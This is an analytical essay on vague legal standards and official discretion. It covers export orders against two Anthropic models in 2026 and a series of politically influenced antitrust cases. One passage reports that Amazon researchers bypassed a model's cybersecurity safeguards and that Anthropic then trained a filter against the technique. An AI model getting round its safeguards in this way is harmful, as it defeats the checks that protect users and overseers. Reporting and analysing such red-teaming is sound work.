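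Lin's ruling removed the § 3252 designation and protects Anthropic's dealings with many civilian agencies, but the § 4713 exclusion remains in force, so the company still hasn't regained its military business. Constantin reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of that month. If the full D.C. Circuit adopts Henderson's reading, it can end the exclusion without deciding whether Hegseth retaliated. The two courts would then still disagree about his motive.

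## Export licensing and the June 2026 order against two AI models

Three months after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreigners from accessing its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide to comply. The department issued the order in a private letter under export control law and withdrew it 18 days later, before any judge had ruled on it. The order is a more direct test of concerns about vague safety rules than the Pentagon's label, because this time officials said they were responding to a dangerous weakness in a model and relied on a regulation about "unacceptable risk".

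### How export licensing works

American controls on products with both civilian and military uses start from the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes. The list describes products by technical features, such as a chip's processing power. An exporter looks up its product and the buyer's country to find out whether it needs a licence. Officials at the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications alongside BIS. The system combines a rule with a standard, as Montana's current speed law does. Anyone with the specifications can check whether a chip exceeds the threshold on the list, but officials have to judge whether a particular sale would harm national security.

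Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, even inside the United States, counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule doesn't treat U.S. citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign nationals.

An is-informed letter bypasses the list by telling one company that it now needs a licence for a specified export. It binds the company at once, without advance notice or public comment. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to American firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and public rules often follow, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Speed and secrecy are useful if, for example, officials learn that a shipment of sensors is bound for a missile factory, because writing a regulation would take months and publishing it would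 warn the factory. But secrecy also prevents a company that receives a letter from finding out whether a competitor with a similar product got one too, unless the competitor or the government reveals it.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the bureau doesn't necessarily put letters through the interagency review it uses for licences (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce can therefore impose a licence requirement on its own, although three other departments have a say once the company applies for the licence.

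### What courts can review

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn arbitrary decisions, as Judge Lin did with the Pentagon's label. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 removes most of that protection. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, exempts "the functions exercised" under the export statute from the general rules on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, with two exceptions for penalties. A company can therefore demand a hearing if BIS wants to fine it, but has no equivalent right if it obeys a letter it considers illegal.

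A company can appeal within the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* lets anyone directly harmed by a BIS action ask the under secretary to reconsider it, with some exclusions. In June 2026 such an appeal would have been awkward, because Under Secretary Kessler's superior, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, had signed the letter.

Courts still hear a few cases. In 2020 Commerce added Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, to its Entity List of foreign parties that generally may not receive American exports. Commerce accused the company of using forced labour, which Changji denied. The company argued that Congress had tied the list to threats such as terrorism and weapons proliferation, and mentioned human rights only in a different part of the Act. Judge Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit, rejected that argument in *Changji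 Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022).

Because Congress had ruled out the usual legal challenge, Changji had to show that Commerce had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, by breaking a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. An ordinary misreading of the statute isn't enough, and the court repeated an earlier description of such claims as a Hail Mary pass, a desperate last throw in American football. The court also gave Commerce extra deference because the case involved foreign policy and national security. Commerce won by relying on a catch-all clause that allows any other lawful action "necessary to carry out" the Act.

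Vague wording helps the government under *ultra vires* review, because a provision whose meaning people can reasonably dispute will rarely contain a clear prohibition. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, it would count against the government, at least in principle. Moloney (2025), who wants to protect BIS's authority, still observes that the Act's scope keeps expanding "without clear justification". The exemption does not cover constitutional claims such as retaliation, since it names only sections of the Administrative Procedure Act. But a retaliation claim needs evidence of motive, and an unexplained letter provides very little.

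### From the letter to the withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on Tuesday, June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company sold Fable to the public with safeguards that block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

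Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also competes with it. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the letter followed a 24-hour scramble.

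The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026), and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have helped to fix the problem. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

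One of the two legal provisions Lutnick cited, Section 4817 of the U.S. Code, lets Commerce control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It expressly allows Commerce to impose interim controls by "informing a person that a license is required". But those controls apply to technologies that the government has already identified through an interagency process that includes a public comment period. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) reproduces a letter in which four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed that process for these models. If it hadn't, its exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act would not obviously excuse it, because the export statute itself requires the comment period. That requirement is probably the closest thing in the case to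 a "clear and mandatory" limit.

The second provision is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets BIS require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran. It doesn't state how likely or how serious the diversion must be. It covers only certain countries, but Lutnick's letter also applied to Canadians and Britons. The government could answer that a narrower order would have been easy to evade, because an online user in China can pose as one in Canada. BIS reviews applications under this provision with a presumption of denial, so the offer of a licence was of little use.

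Anthropic's engineers met officials over the following days, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He left the controls on Fable in place until June 30, when he withdrew the whole order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he based the decision on BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models. Public access to Fable resumed on July 1.

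### Two accounts of the warning

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, gave the administration's side, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown that people could get past Fable's safeguards, and he thought the result came close to a working cyberweapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. When it refused, he said, they reluctantly used export controls against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler later testified that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

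Anthropic says the problem was much smaller. The company had deliberately set Fable's safeguards to block many harmless requests along with the harmful ones, and it says Amazon's technique unlocked only harmless ones, for routine defensive work. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. The company still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

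These tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they don't establish what an attacker could have got out of Fable with more effort. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so officials had reason to worry about any weakness in the safeguards that separate the two.

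In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) distinguishes two theories of when a government should control a model. Under the first, it should act only if the model adds to what adversaries can already do. Under the second, a dangerous capability is enough even if other models have it, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. Anthropic's tests are strong evidence against control under the first theory. They are irrelevant under the second, but that theory would also have required a licence for GPT-5.5, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control comparable models. Hoefer adds that no published standard connects the results of the government's tests to particular restrictions.

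Anthropic's alleged refusal is the main remaining legitimate reason for treating it differently. It would be a good reason, because a safety agency should be tougher on a company that won't fix a fault than on one that will. But outsiders can't assess the alleged refusal without knowing what officials asked for and how long Anthropic had to respond. Rasser says the whole affair took about a day, and Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

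OpenAI limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, on June 26 after discussions with the administration, according to a letter from five senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). So both companies came under pressure over their models' hacking abilities, though only Anthropic received an order backed by penalties. The senators accepted that the administration may have been responding to real dangers, but asked how it would ensure consistent treatment of developers with comparable models.

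The evidence that Commerce wanted to punish Anthropic is weaker than the evidence that the Pentagon did. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right about the company, but Lutnick signed it, and the published extracts from Lutnick's letter contain nothing like Hegseth's attacks on Anthropic's views. Commerce also lifted the controls once the company had a fix, which an official who wanted to punish it would have had less reason to do.

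However, Anthropic offered more than the fix. By the time Lutnick withdrew the order, it had promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models, dedicated staff for joint work, and computing power for government testing. Some of these commitments extended existing cooperation, and they may well make the models safer. But Anthropic made them while Commerce was keeping Fable off the market, within a month of an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's voluntary procedure. A developer could reasonably conclude that the procedure is mandatory in practice.

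### Is using a model an export?

Even if the danger was real, Commerce may have lacked the power to address it this way. The deemed-export rule covers the "release" of technology. When a customer asks Fable a question, the model runs in a data centre and returns an answer, but the customer never receives the weights needed to run a copy. Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit for export law, but a control on weights alone would hardly have affected ordinary users.

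The government's past statements also weaken its position. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote access to software as outside export control if the provider transfers no technology or source code. All three were still on the bureau's website in June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that members thought it had none. This isn't conclusive, since legislators sometimes act just to remove a doubt.

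The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might reply. Commerce's best argument is probably that a rival could train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers let a competitor reproduce much of the model, giving access starts to resemble giving away the technology. But BIS stated in 2016 that potential access is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though skilled engineers can work backwards from it to the source code.

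"Release" plainly covers acts such as handing someone a blueprint, but whether it covers chatbots is unclear, which makes it a standard example of open texture. A judge who cared most about the law's purpose might extend the word to a model that helps foreign spies, much as the English appeal court extended "vehicle" to a chicken coop in Lawrence Burr's case. The argument against extending it is stronger here than it was for Burr, because the cloud industry had relied for years on the agency's published view that remote access was not an export.

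A separate statute, on economic sanctions, protects the exchange of "informational materials" such as publications and films. According to the Harvard Law Review, the export regulations lack this limit. But Commerce may not use section 4817, on which Lutnick relied, against technology that the sanctions statute protects. No court has decided whether an AI model or its answers count as informational materials.

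Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that no statute authorised the order and that Congress must clearly authorise an agency to take on such an important power. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a page published by Legion's own lawyers. Anthropic never sued over the order. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and negotiation got its models back faster than a court probably would have. Commerce therefore keeps a power that no judge has ruled on, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that this or any later administration could use it against any laboratory that becomes inconvenient.

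### Nvidia's chips and ZTE's reprieve

The closest precedent for the Anthropic letter concerned Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the numerical limits in the public export rules so that it could sell the chip in China. In April 2025 the government told the company that it needed a licence to do so, because buyers might put H20s into a Chinese supercomputer. A letter lets officials respond to such a design before they rewrite the rule. The government imposed the same requirement on AMD's comparable chip, the MI308, so Nvidia had little basis for claiming that officials had singled it out. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

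The government's next steps are harder to defend. In July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. Taking a share of the revenue did not reduce any danger that H20s in China posed to the United States, and if they posed none, the licence requirement had lost its purpose. Officials argued that selling China weaker chips would keep its companies dependent on American technology. That argument supports granting the licences but not charging for them. The Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Neither company sued, presumably because they preferred keeping 85% of the revenue to losing the sales.

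Officials can also use their discretion to rescue a company that has plainly broken the rules. ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally sending American technology to Iran. In April 2018, Commerce found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible and banned American firms from supplying it for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips and soon stopped its main operations. In May, while negotiating with China over trade, Trump posted that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business because too many Chinese jobs would be lost. By July, Commerce had replaced the ban with a $1 billion fine, $400 million held in reserve, new directors and outside compliance monitors.

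Those terms were still severe, and a president may legitimately weigh a trade agreement against a penalty. ZTE had broken specific promises in a written settlement, so vague wording played no part in the reversal, and a more precise statute would not have prevented it.

### Licences to speak

A company challenging this kind of bargaining as favouritism would normally need evidence of motive or of a similar company that was treated better. Free speech law offers another way to bring a challenge when officials license expression. In *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), an Ohio city required newspapers to get the mayor's permission each year to keep news racks on public pavements. The mayor could refuse for almost any stated reason, or add any conditions that seemed "necessary and reasonable". The Plain Dealer, a Cleveland newspaper, sued without applying for a permit, so it could not show that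 the mayor had treated it badly. The Supreme Court still ruled in its favour, four to three.

The Court saw two dangers in such a law. A newspaper that needs the mayor's permission every year may soften its coverage of the mayor, and no judge will see the articles it decided not to print. A biased mayor can also refuse a permit and invent a respectable reason afterwards, and without a standard for granting permits, a court can't easily tell that the reason is false. A claimant can therefore challenge the mayor's unlimited discretion without proving that anyone has abused it. The Court didn't give the head shop in *Hoffman Estates* that option, because it considered the shop's fear of arbitrary enforcement speculative. But the *Lakewood* rule applies only to licences closely connected with expression, so a builder who suspected the same mayor of favouritism over building permits would have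 to prove it.

In the 1990s, programmers made this argument against export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. The government then classed encryption as a munition and told him he needed a licence. After responsibility moved to the Commerce Department, officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy interests. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one in 1999 that this gave officials too much power over speech, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The panel also objected that the rules set no firm deadline for a decision and allowed no judicial review.

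That ruling is not binding precedent because the full Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules before the full court could decide. A judge in Washington had earlier sided with the government in a similar case. EFF, the digital rights group that backed Bernstein, argues that restricting AI models raises the same constitutional concerns.

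This argument would have suited Anthropic or Legion because neither would have needed to prove what Lutnick was thinking. The 2018 Act still excludes ordinary judicial review, which was one of the panel's objections. The government would probably answer that its regulation does contain a standard, since it names countries and military uses, and that Fable is a tool, not a form of expression. The first answer is weak because Lutnick applied the order to the whole world despite the list of countries. The second is stronger, since a court might protect source code that programmers read but not a running model that finds flaws in other people's software. However, Fable also writes essays and answers questions about history, and the order restricted those uses too.

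### A measurement from tariffs

These are all single cases, and outsiders have to infer what officials were thinking. The closest study of favouritism across many decisions is about tariffs. When the first Trump administration put tariffs on Chinese imports in 2018 and 2019, American companies could ask the US Trade Representative to exempt particular products. Officials considered whether the product was available outside China, whether the tariff would cause "severe economic harm", and whether the product was important to China's industrial plans. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2021 that no single factor was essential to a decision. Officials had refused about 87% of some 53,000 requests, mostly because the company had not shown severe economic harm.

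In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (2025), Veljko Fotak and three co-authors studied about 7,000 tariff exemption requests from publicly traded companies. They matched each request to the company's political donations and used regression to compare otherwise similar companies. Officials approved about 15% of these requests. The chance of approval was about 1 in 5 for companies that gave to Republicans and about 1 in 10 for companies that gave to Democrats.

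The lower figure for Democratic donors is more revealing. Companies that donate heavily may be larger and hire better lawyers, but those advantages should help donors to both parties, so they don't explain why companies that gave to Democrats did worse than average. The two groups may still have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how easily they could have bought the same parts in Vietnam.

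The study covers tariff exemptions, which thousands of companies wanted at the same time. It isn't evidence about how officials treat AI developers, because an export order against an AI model is a rare burden that officials impose on one company for security reasons, and they may have to decide within a day. Outside researchers also couldn't repeat the study with is-informed letters, because the government doesn't publish them.

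## Antitrust enforcement under broad wording

American officials have enforced loosely worded antitrust laws since 1890, a much longer record than a few export orders provide. The Sherman Act, passed that year, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 forbids "unfair methods of competition". Neither law defines its main phrase. In 1914 Congress considered listing the unfair methods but decided against it because it expected companies to keep inventing new ones, and lawmakers now make much the same argument about AI. If vague wording alone let officials persecute unpopular companies, antitrust should offer many examples. It offers some, but in several of the best-known cases officials helped a company instead of punishing one.

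### What narrowed the words

Judges did most of the narrowing of the Sherman Act's broad wording, one case at a time. Taken literally, the Act would forbid a bakery from promising to buy all its flour from one mill for a year, because the promise restrains the bakery's trade with other mills. After the Supreme Court limited the Act to unreasonable restraints, judges sorted common practices into groups. Competitors who fix prices break the law whatever their reasons. For most other agreements, the government has to show that the harm to competition outweighs any benefit.

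Economic tests made some of these questions more exact. Since 1993, anyone who accuses a company of charging illegally low prices has had to show that the company sold below cost and could expect to recover its losses later by charging more. An official who dislikes a discount chain therefore can't win a case against it just by calling its prices ruinous.

For mergers, the Justice Department and the FTC publish guidelines. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The guidelines turn this into arithmetic with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares:

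HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A market of ten companies with 10% each has an HHI of 1,000. If two companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if the index rises by more than 100 and ends above 1,800.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed in 2024 to buy its competitor Juniper Networks. According to figures in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), Juniper had about 10.7% of the market for large organisations' wireless networks and HPE had about 16%. The merger would raise the index by 2 × 16 × 10.7, or about 342. The government's expert put the post-merger level at 3,874, far above the threshold.

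Companies can calculate how a merger would change the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, before they sign a deal, though they may dispute which products belong in the market. Judges treat the federal merger guidelines as persuasive but not binding, and the agencies can rewrite them. Before 2023, the agencies' guidelines called for presuming harm only if a merger left the index above 2,500 and raised it by more than 200 points.

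Officials also know they may have to convince a judge. The Justice Department has to sue to block a merger. The FTC can hold its own hearings, but a company that loses can appeal to a federal court. In 1984 an appeals court threw out an FTC order against two makers of petrol additives. The court warned that without a clearer standard for "unfair methods", the law would be open to "arbitrary or capricious administration".

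### Nixon and the television networks

President Richard Nixon's White House tapes contain direct evidence of an official using antitrust to influence what companies broadcast. In 1971 Attorney General John Mitchell wanted to sue ABC, CBS and NBC for monopolising prime-time programmes, but Nixon held the case back. *If Trump White House is meddling in AT&T deal* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2017) quotes Nixon telling an aide, Charles Colson, that if the threat of "screwing them" would help more with the networks' programming than a lawsuit, "then keep the threat". Colson called the pending case "one hell of a club". White House staff regularly measured how much airtime the networks gave to stories for and against the president.

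When the government sued in April 1972, the Department of Justice (1972) said the networks had used their control of airtime to monopolise prime-time entertainment and obtain valuable interests in programmes. The theory was serious. Judge Robert Kelleher (1978) explained in *United States v. Nat. Broadcasting Co., Inc* that, according to the government, independent producers had to accept the networks' terms or not deal at all. Those terms often gave the network the right to sell repeats to local stations, which could be worth a large part of a programme's profit.

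Kelleher dismissed the suits in November 1974 because the government had not complied with court orders. Nixon had resigned by then, but President Gerald Ford's Justice Department refiled the same claims within a month. The networks argued that the prosecution had an unconstitutional purpose, but Kelleher let the case continue. All three networks settled under court decrees in 1978 and 1980. In 1992 the Department of Justice said the decrees' restrictions were no longer necessary and might be harming competition.

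The tape is strong evidence of why Nixon delayed the suit, but it doesn't prove that the networks softened their coverage or that the suit was baseless. A new administration would have had little reason to revive the case if its only purpose had been to pressure Nixon's critics.

### Nixon and ITT

Nixon's other intervention favoured International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), a conglomerate that owned businesses from hotels to bakeries. Richard McLaren, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, sued in 1969 to stop ITT from acquiring the food service company Canteen, the fire alarm company Grinnell and the insurer Hartford. *Politics, Policy, and Antitrust* (Baker and Niefer, 2026) describes how far McLaren stretched the Clayton Act. His department argued that a merger could be illegal because it concentrated economic power in general, even if the two companies would never compete.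 Its expert predicted harm in "numerous though undesignated" lines of commerce. A Connecticut judge rejected this argument in the Grinnell case because the government had to show harm in a specific market.

McLaren wanted to appeal. On April 19, 1971, the day before a filing was due, Nixon telephoned Deputy Attorney General Richard Kleindienst and ordered him to "leave the God damned thing alone". The Nixon Presidential Library's transcript of the call, *Conversation No. 2-2*, also records Nixon saying that McLaren would be out within an hour if the order was not understood. Two days later Mitchell told Nixon that, leaving the merits aside, the order was a "bad political mistake". Nixon replied that he didn't "give a damn about the merits either", according to the library's *WSPF transcript of a conversation between the President and John Mitchell*. Kleindienst had threatened to resign, and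 Nixon relented.

The department filed the appeal but settled all three cases that summer. ITT kept Hartford and agreed to sell Canteen, the car rental company Avis, two other businesses and part of Grinnell. In February 1972 the columnist Jack Anderson alleged that ITT had bought the settlement by promising a reported $400,000 towards the Republican convention.

The tapes establish that Nixon gave the order, and Kleindienst pleaded guilty in 1974 to a misdemeanour for not telling the Senate about the order. Nobody has proved that ITT bought the settlement. Baker and Niefer think McLaren settled on the merits, since he won large concessions after losing in court. The government's chief Supreme Court lawyer had expected to lose all three cases, and a judge later found no sign of bad faith in the negotiations. Baker worked under McLaren and is not neutral, but the settlement's terms support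 his view.

Nixon could also have cited a respectable policy reason. His own task force, under the economist George Stigler, had advised that "nebulous fears" about the size of conglomerates did not justify attacking them. Under a broadly worded law, a president who sincerely prefers a narrow reading may give the same order as one who is doing a company a favour. The tape helps to distinguish these motives only because Nixon talked so freely.

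### AT&T and the four carmakers

AT&T tried to prove in court that the government had a political motive for suing to block its merger, but never got the evidence it wanted. In October 2016 it agreed to buy Time Warner, the owner of CNN, for about $85 billion. Donald Trump, then a candidate who often attacked CNN, promised to block the deal, and the Justice Department sued in November 2017. AT&T asked for records of contacts between the White House and the department. It also pointed to Comcast's purchase of NBCUniversal, a similar deal that the government had allowed in 2011 with conditions on Comcast's conduct.

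Judge Richard Leon refused the request in February 2018. He applied the test under which Christopher Armstrong's claim had failed, and held that AT&T had not credibly shown that the government had singled it out. The Comcast deal was a weak comparison because the government had challenged that deal too before settling.

Makan Delrahim, who ran the Antitrust Division, denied receiving any instructions from the White House. He said he distrusted settlements that left the government to police a company's conduct for years, a view that officials of both parties have held. But before his appointment, he had said he did not see the AT&T deal as a major antitrust problem. In 2019 the New Yorker reported that Trump had told an adviser to have the Justice Department sue, and that the adviser had not passed the order on. Trump was publicly hostile to CNN and the deal, but his influence on the lawsuit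 remains an allegation.

AT&T won anyway. After a six-week trial, Leon ruled in June 2018 that the government had not proved the merger would harm competition, and an appeals court agreed. The government had to prove this whatever its motive, so AT&T didn't need to show what Trump wanted.

In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emission limits than the Trump administration wanted. Trump attacked the deal on Twitter on August 21. A week later, the Antitrust Division wrote to the companies to ask whether they had illegally agreed among themselves to limit competition. John Elias, a career lawyer in the division, testified to Congress in 2020 that its political leaders had told staff to open an investigation the day after Trump's tweets. The government never sued the carmakers, so no court ruled on whether they had broken the law.

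Delrahim answered that a good cause does not excuse an agreement between competitors. He was right about the law, since four carmakers could use a promise about emissions to avoid competing on fuel economy. But each company had made its commitments to a state regulator, which gave it a strong defence. The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. The sequence of events is documented. Elias, an insider, described the order under oath, but the department disputed that politics had driven the inquiry.

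### The HPE–Juniper settlement

The government sued to stop HPE from buying Juniper in January 2025, in the first days of Trump's second term. HPE hired three well-connected advisers, including Mike Davis, who had posted "3 into 2? You must sue" on X in response to the lawsuit.

The Antitrust Division's leaders wanted HPE to sell Juniper's entire wireless business. HPE offered to license some of Juniper's source code, and later offered to sell Instant On, a product line for smaller businesses with about 0.1% of the market. It also offered to invest in American factories and universities, though these investments had no connection to competition in wireless networks. On June 5, Gail Slater, the head of the division, turned the company down. At the end of the meeting, her deputy, Roger Alford, told each person "No more lobbyists" as he shook their hand.

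HPE then appealed to more senior officials. Stanley Woodward, the acting associate attorney general, took over the negotiations and settled on June 27, less than two weeks before the trial. The settlement required the source code licence and the sale of Instant On. HPE drafted the public statement explaining the settlement, and the department changed little in it. In July the department fired Alford and another deputy, William Rinner, for "insubordination". Slater left in February 2026.

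Most of this became public because twelve states and the District of Columbia joined the case and spent almost three months gathering documents and testimony. The government and HPE did not seriously contest the states' chronology. Other claims have weaker support. Alford testified that Davis threatened to "destroy" Slater's job, but he heard this from Slater. He also says political connections decided the outcome. HPE says it went to senior officials because the division kept changing its position and ignored the merger's benefits for national security, and intelligence officials did support the deal.

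Judge Casey Pitts approved the settlement in August 2026 despite finding two violations of the Tunney Act. Congress passed that law in 1974, after the ITT affair, so that judges would review antitrust settlements in public. HPE had not disclosed its contacts with CIA and Defense Department officials, and the Justice Department had not disclosed other remedies it had considered. Pitts held that he could not reject a settlement solely because of how officials had reached it. He had to compare it with the likely outcome if he refused. The merged company would have about 27% of the market, just below the 30% at which the Supreme Court presumes harm, so the government might lose at trial. The government could also drop the case without his permission, and he had no power to block the merger himself.

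Gibson Dunn, HPE's law firm, emphasises that Pitts rejected every substantive objection. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval*, from the California Attorney General's office, describes a settlement approved "under duress" because the government might otherwise have walked away. Legal experts quoted in the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) doubt that the Act can still police such deals. The states can still bring their own case against the merger.

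Woodward accepted terms that the division's leaders had called inadequate, and two of those leaders then lost their jobs. These facts are stronger evidence of favouritism than the weak settlement alone, which does not prove it because officials with a doubtful case also accept weak terms. Some of the division's own staff may have advised against suing.

### A study of merger reviews

*Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2017) examines mergers between publicly listed American companies from 1998 to 2010. It tests whether companies did better in review if they were based in the state or district of a senior member of the House or Senate judiciary committees, which oversee the antitrust agencies. Companies must report every merger above a certain size, so the study avoids the usual problem that officials choose which cases to open.

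The effects were largest for the mergers most likely to harm competition. When the seniority of the buyer's representatives rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between companies), such a merger was 12.1% more likely to get an early all-clear, and its review was about six days (4.2%) shorter. Better representation for the company being bought had the opposite effect on average, making an early all-clear 8.1% less likely and the review about four days longer. But it sped up reviews of friendly takeovers and slowed reviews of hostile ones, which suggests that politicians were helping local companies get what they wanted.

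The researchers then checked whether something else could explain the results. When a committee's membership changed for reasons unrelated to mergers, outcomes changed too. Representation on other powerful committees that don't oversee antitrust made no detectable difference. The published version, *The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2020), concludes that politics interferes with the agencies' independence.

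The study is good evidence of modest favouritism through Congress, but it did not test whether presidents punish their critics. It also left out mergers that companies abandoned during review, which may include some of those that officials pressed hardest. And agencies decide whether to grant early clearance without a judge.

### Qualcomm and Nvidia in China

China's Anti-Monopoly Law, in force since 2008, is at least as open-ended as American law. It forbids dominant companies from selling at "unfairly high" prices, and its stated purposes include the public interest and the healthy development of the "socialist market economy". Regulators can investigate, decide the case and impose fines of up to 10% of a company's annual sales. A company can sue afterwards, but Chinese judges work under the leadership of the Communist Party. In 2017 the country's chief justice denounced judicial independence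 as a false Western ideal.

In February 2015 China's planning agency fined the American chip designer Qualcomm 6.09 billion yuan, about $975 million, or 8% of its 2013 sales in China. The agency said Qualcomm had abused its dominance by charging for expired patents, bundling patents that phone makers didn't need with ones they did, and attaching unfair conditions to chip sales. Qualcomm did not appeal, and it agreed to calculate royalties on 65% of a phone's price, which reduced a 5% royalty to 3.25% of the full price.

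Critics, including the US Chamber of Commerce, said that China was using the law to help its own manufacturers, and Chinese phone makers did gain from lower royalties. But other governments also objected to Qualcomm's licensing. South Korea fined the company in 2016, and the country's highest court later upheld the fine. The US FTC sued in 2017. So the Chinese case probably had both a real legal basis and an industrial motive.

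The timing of the Nvidia case is more suspicious. In 2020, China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. On December 9, 2024, a week after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports, China's market regulator announced an investigation into whether Nvidia had violated antitrust law and the conditions of the approval. In September 2025, during trade talks in Madrid, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law, but gave almost no detail.

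Nvidia may well have failed to supply some products, because American export law forbade it to. But critics see the case as leverage in trade talks, and the White House's account supports them. In November 2025 the White House announced that China had agreed, as part of a trade deal, to end its investigations of American chip companies, including antitrust investigations. The deal covered tariffs and minerals, and did nothing to stop any harm Nvidia's conduct may have caused Chinese customers.

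### Courts or wording?

These cases suggest a hypothesis: whether officials must persuade an independent court matters more than how precisely the law is worded.

| Official action | Did officials need a judge's agreement? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to sue the networks (1971) | No | Nixon kept the threat in place for months |
| Order to drop the ITT appeal (1971) | No | Other officials resisted, and Nixon relented |
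| Suit against AT&T (2017) | Yes | The government lost |
| Inquiry into four carmakers (2019) | No | The department closed it after about five months |
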